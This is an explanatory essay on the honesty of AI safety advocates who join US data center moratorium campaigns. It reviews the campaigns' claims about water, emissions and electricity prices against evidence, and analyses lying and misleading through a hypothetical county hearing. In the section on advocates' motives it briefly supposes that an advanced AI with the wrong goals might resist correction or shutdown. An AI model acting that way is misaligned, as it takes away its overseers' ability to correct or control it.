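# Honesty when AI safety advocates join data center campaigns whose arguments they reject

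## What the dispute is about

Campaigns against data centers in the United States bring together people who want the same decision for different reasons. Most members argue from local grievances about wells, electric bills, noise and air. A smaller number of supporters are AI safety advocates, who campaign or write mainly to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI, meaning the possibility that it causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Many of these advocates believe that some of the campaigns' arguments are false or badly misleading. Others accept the arguments but would give a different reason for their vote. The dispute is about what honesty requires of these advocates when they join.

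### Why AI needs data centers

A data center is one or more buildings full of computers that store and process data for users elsewhere. The United States has had them for decades, but AI has increased their number and size. Developers train a modern AI system by running thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, adjusting the system's internal numbers until it predicts its training data well. Answering each user's question then takes further computation, so demand for computing grows with the size of the systems and the number of people who use them. The chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which many operators remove by evaporating water. The two best-known complaints about data centers are that they use too much electricity and too much water.

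According to Pew Research Center's *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (2026), the country had more than 3,000 operating data centers in February 2026 and at least 1,500 more in development. While 87 percent of the existing ones are in urban areas, two-thirds of the planned ones are in rural areas and 39 percent are in counties that have none today, which helps explain why the subject has reached so many county boards at once. Data centers used 108 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2020 and 183 in 2024, when they accounted for a little over 4 percent of national consumption. They are projected to use 426 in 2030. Their share varies by state, and in Virginia they used about 26 percent of the electricity supply in 2023.

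### The campaign and its two letters

On December 8, 2025, a group of organizations asked Congress for a national moratorium, a temporary legal ban on approving or building new data centers. Food & Water Watch, an environmental advocacy group, convened them, and it puts their number at over 230 in Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech’s AI Data Centers* (2026). In the letter itself, Food & Water Watch's *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025), the signatories listed five harms:

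- Electricity use: if the number of data centers triples in five years, they will consume as much power as about 30 million households.
- Water use: the same tripling would take as much water as 18.5 million households use, for cooling alone.
- Climate: fossil fuels supply 56 percent of the electricity that data centers run on.
- Electricity prices: rates rose 21.3 percent from 2021 to 2024, which the signatories blamed largely on the build-out.
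- Jobs: an AI executive had warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

They also mentioned social instability and economic concentration in passing, but not extinction, loss of control or any other catastrophic risk. The signatories include Greenpeace USA, Friends of the Earth, Physicians for Social Responsibility, several riverkeepers and many groups that formed to fight fracking or nuclear waste. None of the signatories is known mainly for work on catastrophic risk.

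A larger group wrote to Congress on June 11, 2026. Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) counts more than 520 organizations and describes their target as "hyperscale" data centers, the very large kind that big technology companies use. The published passages repeat the December letter almost word for word, naming energy demand, fossil fuel pollution, strained water supplies, higher electricity prices, lost jobs, social instability and economic concentration. As quoted in Common Dreams' *Alarmed by 'Rapid, Largely Unregulated Rise' of AI Data Centers* (2026), the groups want the ban to last until "adequate regulations" protect communities, families, the environment and health.

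The organizers launched the Stop Data Centers Coalition the same day. It is meant to put the members and resources of national groups behind state and local campaigns. Its founding members differ in emphasis. MediaJustice objects that developers disproportionately pick low-income, rural and minority communities. Third Act, a group of older activists, talks about climate, energy bills and democracy. The Citizens Action Coalition of Indiana wants to give lawmakers time to catch up. Many of the groups also back the federal moratorium bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

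AI safety advocates who join data center campaigns are joining a movement that often succeeds. More than 500 jurisdictions had approved moratoria or bans before the November 2026 midterms, according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026), and voters then passed 40 of the 41 ballot measures that restricted data centers. Results at the state level are more mixed. Maine's governor vetoed a moratorium. Kolhatkar's *The Fight Against Data Centers Is Bringing Americans Together* (2026) recounts that New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year pause but had yet to sign a somewhat stronger bill that the legislature had passed.

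### What opponents say when pollsters ask

Gallup's first question about data centers, asked between March 2 and 18, 2026, was whether people favored or opposed "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI technology. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 71 percent were opposed, 48 percent strongly and 23 percent somewhat, while 20 percent were somewhat in favor and 7 percent strongly in favor. In the same survey, 53 percent opposed a nuclear power plant in their area.

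Opposition to local data centers has grown in polling by Heatmap, a news outlet that covers climate and energy. Its pollster, Embold Research, surveyed 2,045 registered voters by text message between August 8 and 13, 2026, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Three-quarters said they would oppose a new data center near where they live, and 61 percent of the whole sample said they would oppose it strongly. A year earlier, Common Dreams reported, 42 percent of the public were opposed and 43 percent were in favor.

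Newer polls also show majorities against local data centers. In a CNBC poll conducted from October 14 to 18, 63 percent of registered voters opposed an AI data center within 10 miles of their home and 13 percent supported one, according to UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes*. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* gives the most recent figure, from November 23. These numbers are lower than Heatmap's, but the questions differ too much to say that opposition has begun to fall.

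The polls probably differ partly because they offered different answers. Gallup gave people no middle option, while a quarter of respondents in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey neither supported nor opposed a local data center (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 2026). Opposition in that survey rose from 49 percent in February and March to 61 percent in June and July. A May poll of 6,872 registered voters by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises leading AI labs, is the outlier. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports that only 34 percent of them would oppose a data center near their home and 38 percent would support one. Yet 49 percent backed a moratorium on new construction, and 16 percent opposed it. Some of these opinions are weakly held. *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez,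 2026) reports a March survey of 2,187 people in which 35 percent favored a national ban and 45 percent were unsure. About a tenth of the sample favored a ban at some level of government while also supporting a data center in their own county.

One way pollsters have asked about people's reasons is to offer a list, as Pew did. In March it asked people whose home energy costs had risen what was behind the increase. About two-thirds named data centers as a major or minor reason, while 85 percent blamed utilities that wanted to make more money. In January and again in August, Pew asked whether data centers were mostly good, mostly bad or neither for a number of things. The share answering "mostly bad" rose from 39 to 54 percent for the environment, from 38 to 50 percent for home energy costs, and from 30 to 49 percent for the quality of life of people nearby. The list did not include catastrophic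 risk.

Open questions are more useful here because people supply the reason themselves. Gallup put one to a web panel in April. Jones reports that half of the opponents mentioned the use of resources, with water and energy at 18 percent each, and 16 percent mentioned pollution. The news site Zeale gives the other categories, which were quality of life (22 percent), a negative view of AI (14 percent), a specific worry about AI such as misuse, privacy or overreliance (13 percent), and jobs (12 percent). None of the published categories is specifically for extinction or loss of human control. Anyone who gave such an answer was presumably counted in the 13 or the 14 percent, and there cannot be many of them.

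Academic survey researchers got a similar result from 1,000 adults in August. Their Talking Points Memo article, *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), reports that 28 percent of respondents raised the environment, 15 percent quality of life, 13 percent distrust of AI and its industry, and 10 percent utility costs. One respondent in the distrust group wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment", which is about as close as the quoted answers come to an AI safety advocate's reason.

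The evidence is mixed on how much AI itself has to do with the opposition to data centers. Between the two Annenberg surveys, opposition to local data centers rose 12 points while expectations of AI's effect on the country did not change, and heavy users of AI opposed data centers about as often as people who never used it. But University of Virginia researchers ran an experiment that compared data centers with warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people weigh the pros and cons of the other three facilities, but judge the AI industry as a whole when the facility is a data center. Both findings may be right, because people could become angrier at the industry without changing their expectations of the technology.

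CNBC's October poll supports the same conclusion as the Virginia experiment. When asked directly, 52 percent of registered voters wanted companies to pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passes safety rules, and 32 percent wanted them to continue. Many people agree with something near the advocates' position when a pollster asks about it, but opponents of a data center rarely raise it when they explain themselves unprompted.

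### Why an AI safety advocate might want a moratorium

The advocates fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, a concern unrelated to water or power lines. Several companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people at most mental work, including scientific research, persuasion and breaking into computers. The goals of such a system emerge from training instead of being written line by line, and researchers have no dependable way to check what it will aim at once it can act on its own. A capable enough system with the wrong goals might resist correction, because a shutdown would interfere with almost any goal. Some advocates worry more that people would use such a system to, for instance, design a pathogen or make a dictatorship permanent. Competition gives every company and government a reason not to slow down alone. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the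 heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Other researchers think the danger is remote or too speculative to guide policy. The question of honesty arises whoever is right, because it requires only that the advocates believe the danger is real.

Computing power is the part of AI that a county board can influence. Software can be copied in seconds, but a data center campus that draws hundreds of megawatts needs land, a zoning decision and a connection to the grid. Fewer data centers would mean less computing power for training the most capable systems, and more time for safety research and laws. The National Security Institute, which wants the United States to win the AI race, counts more than $100 billion in projects that public opposition has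 stalled or blocked. Advocates who hope the race will slow down could see that figure as good news.

A moratorium may do little to slow AI development, which is the advocate's aim. It leaves existing data centers running, and companies may build in another state or abroad. A company short of computing capacity could also prioritize training new systems. But a campaign with public support and a record of winning is hard to pass up for someone who thinks time is short.

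The advocate and the resident both want the data center voted down, but the same concessions may not satisfy them both. A resident might be content once the developer pays for its own power supply, cools its machines without drawing on the aquifer and builds a wall against the noise. None of this makes AI systems safer, so an advocate would have reason to keep opposing the project. Knowing an ally's motive therefore helps the other members predict what that ally will do if the company offers a settlement.

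### Two questions about honesty

The dispute is about whether AI safety advocates may use, or stand behind, an argument that a campaign relies on but that they believe is false or badly misleading. An advocate uses such an argument by, for example, telling a hearing that the project will drain the wells while believing that it won't. Standing behind one is looser, and includes signing a letter that contains the claim, marching under the campaign's banner or giving money to the group that prints its leaflets. It is easy to end up in this position. Clark and colleagues, for example, think that misleading early reporting may have exaggerated the concern about water, but that the concern about electricity is justified. Someone who shares their view and signs the December letter is endorsing at least one argument they doubt, along with others that seem sound.

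Even if every argument a campaign uses is true, the question remains whether advocates must state their motive for joining. An advocate who joins because she fears human extinction could speak only about electricity rates and get every figure right. She would have said nothing false, but she would have withheld her reason for coming. If she instead announced that fear at the start, she could still be dishonest by repeating a figure about water use that she does not believe.

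The argument needs four terms, and a used car will do to illustrate most of them.

*Lying* is asserting what one believes to be false in order to be believed. For example, a man lies if he tells a buyer that his car has never been in a crash when he knows he drove it into a wall.

*Misleading* means using true statements, or silence where others expect speech, to make someone believe something one thinks is false. For example, when a buyer asks whether a car has been in a crash, the seller replies that his mother used to drive it to church, although she did so only twice.

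*Withholding* means leaving out a fact or a motive without trying to create a false belief about it, as when the man does not mention that he is selling because of his divorce.

An *unstated motive* is a supporter's main reason for joining a campaign, when the supporter has not told the others about it. For example, a shopkeeper might join his neighbors in asking for a bus stop for elderly residents, without telling them that he mainly wants the customers it would bring to his shop, because the stop would be right outside.

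Whether the shopkeeper is withholding or misleading depends on what his neighbors expect him to tell them and what he wants them to think. The same is true of the advocate, and much of the disagreement is about these two questions. Someone who hears a stranger speak against a data center will probably guess that the concern is water, bills or noise, because most opponents give those reasons. An advocate who says nothing leaves that guess uncorrected. Defenders of silence can answer that people bring mixed reasons to every public vote, that few listeners expect a full account of them, and that leaving a guess alone is different from planting it. Critics can reply that the advocate knows the guess is wrong, benefits from it and could correct it in one sentence.

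Opponents of these campaigns are already looking for hidden motives. By June 2026, Food & Water Watch was rebutting reports that foreign adversaries and the Chinese Communist Party were behind the opposition to data centers. It called the claims "laughable" and argued that people with rising electric bills don't need anyone to tell them what a data center does.

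## Water, emissions and electricity prices: how much of each argument holds

How hard it is for an AI safety advocate to join a data center campaign honestly depends partly on whether the campaign's arguments are true. An advocate who knows the evidence on water, emissions and electricity prices would reject some of them, though fewer than the campaign's harshest critics suggest. Several are false for the country as a whole but true for particular towns.

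### Water use across the country

Published figures on water often mix up different quantities. *Withdrawal* is all the water a facility takes from a river, an aquifer or a city supply. *Consumption* is the part that does not go back, mostly because it evaporates. Data centers use water directly, to cool their buildings, and indirectly, through the power plants that supply their electricity.

The usual figure for direct water consumption by US data centers, about 17 billion gallons in 2023, comes from the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* by Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They estimated indirect consumption at 12 times as much, Latitude Media reports. The total is nearly 230 billion gallons.

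Defenders of data centers often compare the centers' water use with golf's. In a public letter, *Data Centers Are Easier on the Environment Than You Might Think*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng compares the 17 billion gallons with about 500 billion for irrigating American golf courses. His golf figure is sound. *Golf courses reduce water usage by 31 percent according to national survey* (Hartmann, 2025) reports that courses applied 1.63 million acre-feet in 2024, or about 531 billion gallons. Golf therefore uses about thirty times as much water as data centers use directly, but only a little over twice as much when the water used by the power plants that supply them is included.

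Experts disagree about whether to count the water used to generate data centers' electricity. Jonathan Koomey, who helped write the 2024 estimate, told WIRED (2025) that he increasingly thinks it should be left out, because people rarely count it for other industries. The argument for including it is that some cooling systems save water on site by using more electricity, so counting only on-site water can make a project look better than it is. Cooley and Shimabuku (2026) put indirect use at 2.4 to 12 times direct consumption in *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?*, a brief for the Pacific Institute, a water research group.

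The national share is small by any of these counts. Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organization in Washington and disputes claims about data centers that he thinks mislead the public, has made this case most prominently. In *The AI Water Issue Is Fake*, he calculates that data centers consumed 0.04 percent of the country's freshwater on site in 2023, and about 0.2 percent when power generation is included. The laboratory's multiplier of 12 would raise the second figure to nearly 0.5 percent.

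These estimates are already old. The Environmental Protection Agency expects direct consumption to reach 38 to 73 billion gallons by 2028 (Fortune, 2026). Google alone used 10.9 billion gallons in 2025 (Willison, 2026), although a company-wide total would include its sites abroad. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) projects that American data centers will consume 60 to 110 billion gallons in 2030 if they use water as intensively as they did in 2024, and about half as much if they become much more efficient. Consumption of 110 billion gallons would be about a fifth of what golf uses now.

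The December 2025 letter to Congress gives a figure for cooling water that is several times too high, though it is plausible as an estimate of all the water involved, including at power plants. The letter's claim about cooling refers to 18.5 million households, which would use about 675 billion gallons a year even at 100 gallons a day each, a low figure for American homes. The highest projection by Han and colleagues for all direct withdrawals in 2030 is 150 billion gallons. But if the 2023 total including power plants tripled, as the signatories assumed the number of data centers would, it would reach almost 690 billion gallons.

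The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, claims in *The Problem of Data Centers* that a single data center consumes as much water as a city of 50,000 people. It took the claim from a 2022 web page by a company called Sensorex. At 80 gallons per person per day, 50,000 people use 4 million gallons a day at home. Cooley and Shimabuku collected data on 65 sites, most of which probably belong to large technology companies. The largest user withdrew an average of 3.9 million gallons a day, so the comparison roughly fits the most extreme case. The median site withdrew 121,000 gallons a day, about what 1,500 people use at home.

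### The figure for Maricopa County

People who dismiss the water argument often cite Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix and is one of the driest places where companies are building many data centers. They say its data centers use 905 million gallons a year, or 0.12 percent of the county's water.

The figure of 905 million gallons is an estimate for all of Arizona by Amber Walsh, an analyst at Bluefield Research. Circle of Blue, a news organization that covers water, published it in 2025. Masley correctly describes it as statewide, but then divides it by the 777 billion gallons that Maricopa County uses in a year, which gives 0.12 percent. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, later presented about 900 million gallons as the county's own use.

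The mistake probably overstates the county's share, because some of Arizona's data centers are outside it. Grist reports a lower estimate for Phoenix from Ceres, a group that advocates sustainable business: 385 million gallons a year. Ceres thinks the number could grow tenfold, but even then it would equal only about 1 percent of residential water consumption in the area.

The 905 million gallons, which Circle of Blue equates with the annual use of nearly 10,000 homes, exclude the water used by power plants. Two water market analysts cited in the Arizona Republic article *Data centers guzzle Arizona’s water and power. We calculated how much* included power generation and estimated that Maricopa's data centers use as much water as 36,000 to 40,000 homes, or about 20 golf courses. The county has many more than 20 golf courses, and Masley estimates that together they use almost 4 percent of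 its water.

In 2023 Arizona stopped approving new housing that would depend on local groundwater outside Buckeye, a city west of Phoenix. The ban does not cover industrial projects. Circle of Blue describes a site there, planned for up to 40 data centers, whose developer intends to drill its own wells and may pump up to 2,000 acre-feet a year. That is about 650 million gallons, over two-thirds of Walsh's estimate for all the state's data centers combined. A homebuilder refused permission to use the same aquifer has a reasonable complaint, whatever share of the state's water the site uses.

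### Why one utility can run short

A town cannot draw on the national water supply. Data centers mostly buy treated water from a local utility, which has to build pipes, pumps and treatment plants large enough for the hottest day of the year, when evaporative cooling also uses the most water. Cooley and Shimabuku report that a data center can use 3 to 30 times its daily average on its peak day, while hospitals usually stay below 3 times. A site that averages 121,000 gallons a day with a peak ten times as high needs about 1.2 million gallons of daily capacity. The utility must have that capacity all year, even if the data center uses it for only a week.

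Data centers also return a smaller share of the water they withdraw. In the same sample, the typical site consumed 74 percent of its withdrawals, compared with about 12 percent for public water supplies in general. Most of the water a town does not consume goes down the drain, and a treatment plant can return it to the river.

Some communities have already reached the limits of their water supply. Han and colleagues describe a developer's request for 6 million gallons a day that might have exhausted the spare supply in Newton County, Georgia. A representative of the water authority said, "we just don't have the water." In a drought-prone Oregon city, Google's data centers consumed about 550 million gallons in 2025, nearly 40 percent of the city's total, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Thirst for Data*.

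Masley accepts that data centers can strain local systems, but he thinks they rarely have. He found only one place, Newton County, where they had contributed to higher water costs, along with other industries and inflation. He also points out that well-known reports of dry taps near Meta's data center in Georgia were about sediment from its construction, before it began operating. This is a fair correction to a common story, but it is less useful for judging planned data centers that the utility has yet to supply, because a county that refuses a project never finds out how it would have affected rates.

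Industry representatives have also made a misleading claim, citing a Virginia study to argue that most data centers use no more water than a large office building. Cooley and Shimabuku found that 91 percent of their 65 sites withdrew more than the average large office building, and that the median site withdrew 6.7 times as much. Their sample probably leans toward big facilities, and the office figures date from 2012, but big facilities now cause most of the disputes.

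A data center can usually use less water by using more electricity. Han and colleagues note that evaporative cooling at a campus in Louisiana cuts electricity demand at summer peaks by 25 to 35 percent compared with cooling that uses no water. Residents who persuade a developer not to draw from the aquifer may therefore increase the load on the grid, so a campaign that raises both water and electricity may have to choose which harm matters more.

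### A unit error in a bestselling book

The best-known mistake about water was in *Empire of AI*, a bestselling book by the journalist Karen Hao. She wrote that a data center Google had proposed in Cerrillos, near Santiago in Chile, could need more than a thousand times as much water as the local population. Her source for the population's use was a government document that labeled cubic meters as liters, which made that use look 1,000 times smaller than it was.

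Masley questioned the number, and Hao (2025) published a correction. Google's environmental filing allowed for 169 liters a second, or about 5.33 billion liters a year. That is about 4.5% more than the roughly 5.10 billion liters that the 88,000 or so residents used in 2019. A rough check would have caught the error, because the original figure implied that each resident used about a sixth of a liter of water a day. Hao acknowledged that she should have checked and took responsibility.

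The corrected claim, that one building could use as much water as a whole district, is still striking. It is based on the most water Google could have drawn, which is probably more than the site would have used on average. Hao used the maximum because she thought any lower figure would be a guess, and because operators sometimes ask for larger allowances later. She says the data center "could use" this much, which is accurate. Chile was also in a long drought, and Google dropped the project after a court ordered it to reconsider the effects of climate change on the aquifer.

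An advocate who repeated the thousandfold figure in good faith was mistaken, but repeating it after reading the correction is lying, even though a true claim about the same data center would still support the opposition.

### Emissions

Data centers' share of the world's electricity is larger than their share of its water but still modest. In 2025 the International Energy Agency estimated that they used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or about 1.5 percent of the roughly 27,500 used worldwide. The agency expected their share to approach 3 percent in 2030. The United States accounted for 183 terawatt-hours, about 44 percent of data centers' electricity use in 2024.

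Projections of data centers' electricity use in the United States have risen quickly. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) estimates that data centers could use 11.8 percent of the country's electricity by 2030, with a range of 9.5 to 15.3 percent. The laboratory's previous range, for 2028, was 6.7 to 12 percent. Marshall (2026) reports in *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* that researchers expect data centers to account for more than 40 percent of the growth in demand over the next five years.

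How much carbon dioxide this adds depends on what generates the power. The 56 percent fossil share in the December letter is close to the national grid's. The AI Now Institute adds that states are keeping coal plants open and building gas plants to serve data centers. It also cites a Center for Biological Diversity estimate that by 2035 data center emissions could equal 44 percent of what the power sector may emit under the national climate target. The percentage is that high partly because the target allows the power sector so few emissions.

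Ng, who thinks these concerns are overstated, puts data centers at around 1 percent of global emissions. He argues that they are the cleanest way to do a given amount of computing, because the big operators waste less electricity on cooling and buy more renewable energy than a typical company running its own servers. He is probably right, but his argument depends on the computing happening anyway, and he concedes that emissions would fall if people did less of it. AI safety advocates want less of it, at least for training the most powerful systems, so Ng's argument gives them little reason to reject the campaign's point about emissions.

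The popular claim that training one AI model emits as much carbon as five cars over their lifetimes is much weaker. It comes from a 2019 estimate for a Google project by researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Masley explains that they assumed Google had trained every candidate model at full size, when it had tested candidates on a small version of the task. They also assumed less efficient chips and data centers than Google used. A later analysis found that the estimate was about 90 times too high. Models have since become much larger, so the corrected number doesn't describe current training either.

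Developers who cannot get a grid connection quickly enough increasingly build their own gas-fired plants next to their data centers. Small turbines often burn more fuel per unit of electricity than large modern gas plants do, and they emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, near people's homes. Pollution from grid power comes from many plants, some of them hundreds of miles away, and part of the grid's supply comes from nuclear, wind and solar plants that emit no carbon as they run.

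Carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate wherever it comes from, but nitrogen oxides mostly harm people nearby. The AI Now Institute reports that Elon Musk's company xAI ran 35 turbines without pollution controls or adequate permits near the Boxtown neighborhood of Memphis. Residents there have reason to object to the local pollution even though data centers produce a small share of world emissions.

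### Electricity prices

Adding a large customer to an electric grid can lower or raise everyone else's bills. Suppose a utility has $100 million a year in fixed costs, such as power lines and substations, and sells 1 billion kilowatt-hours. It must charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover those costs. If a data center buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours and the existing equipment can handle it, the utility spreads the same $100 million over more sales and the charge falls to 8 cents.

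If the utility has to spend another $50 million a year on new lines to serve the data center, the charge rises to 12 cents, and households pay more unless regulators make the data center cover the difference. The break-even point in this example is $25 million a year in new costs. Much of the argument about electricity prices is about whether real projects' costs are above or below their break-even point.

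Past evidence on electricity prices favors the industry. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consulting firm, compared recent price changes across states and found, in a passage Ng quotes, that growth in a state's electricity use "has tended to reduce average retail electricity prices." Masley and others who doubt the local complaints can cite this finding, which is inconsistent with the idea that data centers always push up bills.

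The study used average retail prices, which combine every kind of customer. Big industrial buyers usually pay less per kilowatt-hour than households, so a new data center can lower the average without lowering household bills. The study also covered a period when many grids had spare capacity, which is now running out in the regions where data centers are concentrated.

The strongest evidence that data centers raise prices comes from PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people in Washington, D.C., and 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds *capacity auctions*, in which power plant owners offer to have their plants available when demand peaks in a future year. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough capacity, and the last offer it needs sets the price for nearly all of them. If data centers add to the forecast peak, PJM has to accept more expensive offers,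 which also raises the price of the capacity that serves homes.

In PJM's July 2024 auction, the price rose from about $29 to about $270 per megawatt per day, and the total cost reached $14.7 billion. Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that monitors PJM's markets, calculated what the auction would have cost without data centers and attributed $9.3 billion, or 63 percent, to them. Divided among everyone PJM serves, that is about $140 per person, although businesses pay part of it. Prices rose further in the two 2025 auctions, to about $329 and $333, and would have been higher without a price cap.

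The price also rose because old plants were closing, new ones were waiting years for a grid connection, and PJM had changed its rules to give gas plants less credit for being available in an emergency. The monitor's calculation takes that tight supply as given and estimates what the extra demand cost. This is a good answer to whether data centers raised the price, but a critic could say they would have raised it less if new plants had been built faster.

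Some of the demand may also never arrive. The AI Now Institute points out that developers often request power from several utilities for one project, and that utilities have reasons to overestimate demand. Customers can then pay for capacity and power lines that nobody needs. The institute also says the industry has resisted rules in Georgia and Ohio that would keep these costs off other customers' bills.

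The December letter's claim that data centers were largely behind the 21.3 percent rise in national electricity rates from 2021 to 2024 is harder to defend. Consumer prices rose by about 16 percent over the same years, so most of the increase was ordinary inflation. Data centers' electricity use grew by 75 terawatt-hours between 2020 and 2024, less than 2 percent of national consumption. Natural gas prices also spiked in 2022, and utilities spent heavily on replacing old equipment and repairing storm damage. Data centers could still become a major cause of higher bills nationally, as they already are in PJM's region.

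### Sorting the claims

An informed advocate could sort the campaign's main claims as follows.

| Claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers are draining the country's water | False as usually stated | They consume well under 1 percent of it, even with power plants included |
| A single data center uses as much water as a city of 50,000 | False as usually stated | This roughly fits the largest sites; the median is closer to a town of 1,500 |
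| Cooling three times as many data centers would take the water of 18.5 million households | False as usually stated | The figure makes sense only if it includes power plants |
| Data centers caused most of the recent national rise in electricity rates | False as usually stated | Inflation, fuel and grid spending explain more of it |
| This project would strain our water system | True in some places | It depends on peak-day demand and the utility's spare capacity |
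| This project would pollute our air | True in some places | On-site turbines and diesel generators are the main concern |
| Data centers are raising our electric bills | True in some places | The evidence is strong in PJM's region |
| Data centers' water use should include power plants | Contested among experts | The answer changes the total by a factor of 3 to 13 |
| Growing demand from data centers will raise prices nationally | Contested among experts | Past growth lowered average prices, but spare capacity is shrinking |

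Data centers do add to carbon emissions, and the dispute is about how fast those emissions will grow and whether the computing is worth them. WIRED suggests that much of the anger about water also comes from doubt about AI's worth. On this view, people who never think about the water used to produce a burger object to the water used to run a chatbot because they doubt that AI is worth any. An advocate who shares that doubt for other reasons could say so without citing a bad statistic.

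Residents often lack the facts they need to judge whether a local claim is true. Companies commonly use nondisclosure agreements, and a city in Oregon spent months in court in 2022 trying to keep a newspaper from learning how much water a Google data center used. When a project's peak water demand is secret, advocates and other critics can honestly tell a hearing that the company has not shown the wells will hold out, but not that they will run dry.

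## One county hearing and five ways to take part

An invented case helps compare what an advocate could do at a public hearing. Suppose a rural county board is deciding whether to rezone farmland for a large data center campus. The developer expects to buy an average of 400,000 gallons of water a day from the county utility, and 2 million on the hottest day. The utility draws on a river and can treat 10 million gallons a day. Its existing customers use 5 million on an average day and 6.5 million on the hottest, so even on the hottest day it could supply the campus and have 1.5 million gallons to spare. Many residents have private wells, which draw on an aquifer that neither the utility nor the campus would use. The electric company would have to build a transmission line to serve the campus, and nobody has settled who will pay for it.

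A resident named Nora has read the filings. She fears that advanced AI could kill everyone, and she opposes the campus because she wants AI companies to have less computing power. She thinks the campaign is wrong that the wells will run dry, but that it may well be right that electric bills will rise. She could:

1. tell the board that the wells will run dry;
2. recite true totals of gallons that she knows will alarm people;
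3. speak only about bills and keep quiet about AI;
4. sign the campaign's joint letter, which contains the claim about the wells;
5. give her AI reason, say that she disagrees about the water, and ask for the same vote.

If we leave aside whether very high stakes can excuse deception, philosophers who disagree about much else would agree that Nora shouldn't make the claim about the wells and that she may give her real reason. They would disagree about the alarming totals, the silence about AI and the signature.

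### Telling the board that the wells will run dry

Nora would be lying, just as the car seller was when he denied the crash. The most widely accepted definition of lying, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) calls the traditional one, depends on what the speaker believes when she speaks, so Nora would be lying even if a drought later emptied the wells. The encyclopedia's example is a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a prisoner tries to fool his guards by telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The prisoner has lied even though the comrade happens to be there.

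Nora would fail the standards in two accounts of public argument if she argued from the premise about the wells. In *Judicial Sincerity*, which asks whether judges must believe the reasons they give in their opinions, the legal philosopher Micah Schwartzman (2008) calls a speaker sincere if she intends to say what she says and also believes it. Nora would not believe it. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, John Rawls (1997) says that citizens arguing about laws the state will enforce on everyone should argue from "premises we accept and think others could reasonably accept". Nora's neighbors might accept the premise about the wells, but she doesn't.

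Rawls wrote about constitutional questions and matters of basic justice, and a rezoning vote involves neither. His standard still applies by analogy, because the board's decision will also bind people who disagree with it.

He did describe an honest way to argue from premises one rejects, which he called *conjecture*. For example, if a believer thinks her faith forbids her to tolerate other religions, an atheist could argue from her beliefs that it doesn't, perhaps by suggesting that God himself limits what believers may do to others. Rawls allows this if the argument is "sincere and not manipulative", which means that the atheist must explain his aim and say that he does not hold the premises.

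Nora could meet these conditions by telling a neighbor, "I don't think the wells will run dry, but if you do, you should want the board to vote no." She would be telling the truth. But the atheist uses conjecture to clear up what he takes to be the believer's misunderstanding of her own religion, while Nora would be relying on her neighbor's misunderstanding about an aquifer. She has read the document that would clear it up, and the decent thing would be to show it to the neighbor.

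Schwartzman later defended conjecture against the objection that it is insincere. He also considered whether outsiders have the authority to tell people what their own beliefs imply. That authority matters less for a claim about wells, because anyone can check the claim against the filings.

### Reciting totals that are true and alarming

If Nora says only that the campus would use 146 million gallons of water a year, many people will imagine their wells emptying, as she knows they will. She wouldn't be lying under the traditional definition, because she believes the figure. But she would be misleading people with something true, as the seller did when he mentioned his mother's trips to church. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this a *palter*. Jennifer Saul (2021) argues in *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood* that statistics can mislead in many ways without being false.

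Many people think misleading someone is less bad than lying to them. In a case philosophers often discuss, a dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him yesterday, when he was fine, but knows he has since died. The doctor could say "He's fine" or "I saw him yesterday and he was fine", and most people prefer the second answer because it is true.

Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, argues that this preference is a mistake. If everything else is the same, including the speaker's aim and the effect on the listener, misleading someone with a true statement is morally no better than lying. Nora would want the board to believe that the campus endangers the wells whether she said so or used the total to suggest it. On Saul's view, suggesting it with a true statement would be morally no better than saying it.

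The opposing view is that lying involves a wrong that misleading does not. The legal philosopher Charles Fried held that anyone who asserts something implicitly promises that it is true, and that a liar breaks this promise in making it. A speaker who misleads makes no such promise about the conclusion the listener draws. Sam Berstler argues that liars also treat other speakers of their language unfairly. Roughly, people can learn from one another's statements only because most of them say what they believe, and liars take advantage of this without doing their part. Seana Shiffrin also thinks lying is wrong in a distinctive way, and *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty* treats her case as the main rival to Saul's.

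Viebahn objects that some lies do not involve the unfairness Berstler describes, and that fairness isn't the only moral difference between lying and misleading. *Better Lie!* argues that misleading is generally worse than lying, because a misled listener has to work out what the speaker must have meant, which takes more trust than believing what she said. If Nora mentions 146 million gallons at a hearing about the risks of a data center, a resident will assume she did so because the number is dangerously large. She would be exploiting his expectation that her remarks are relevant.

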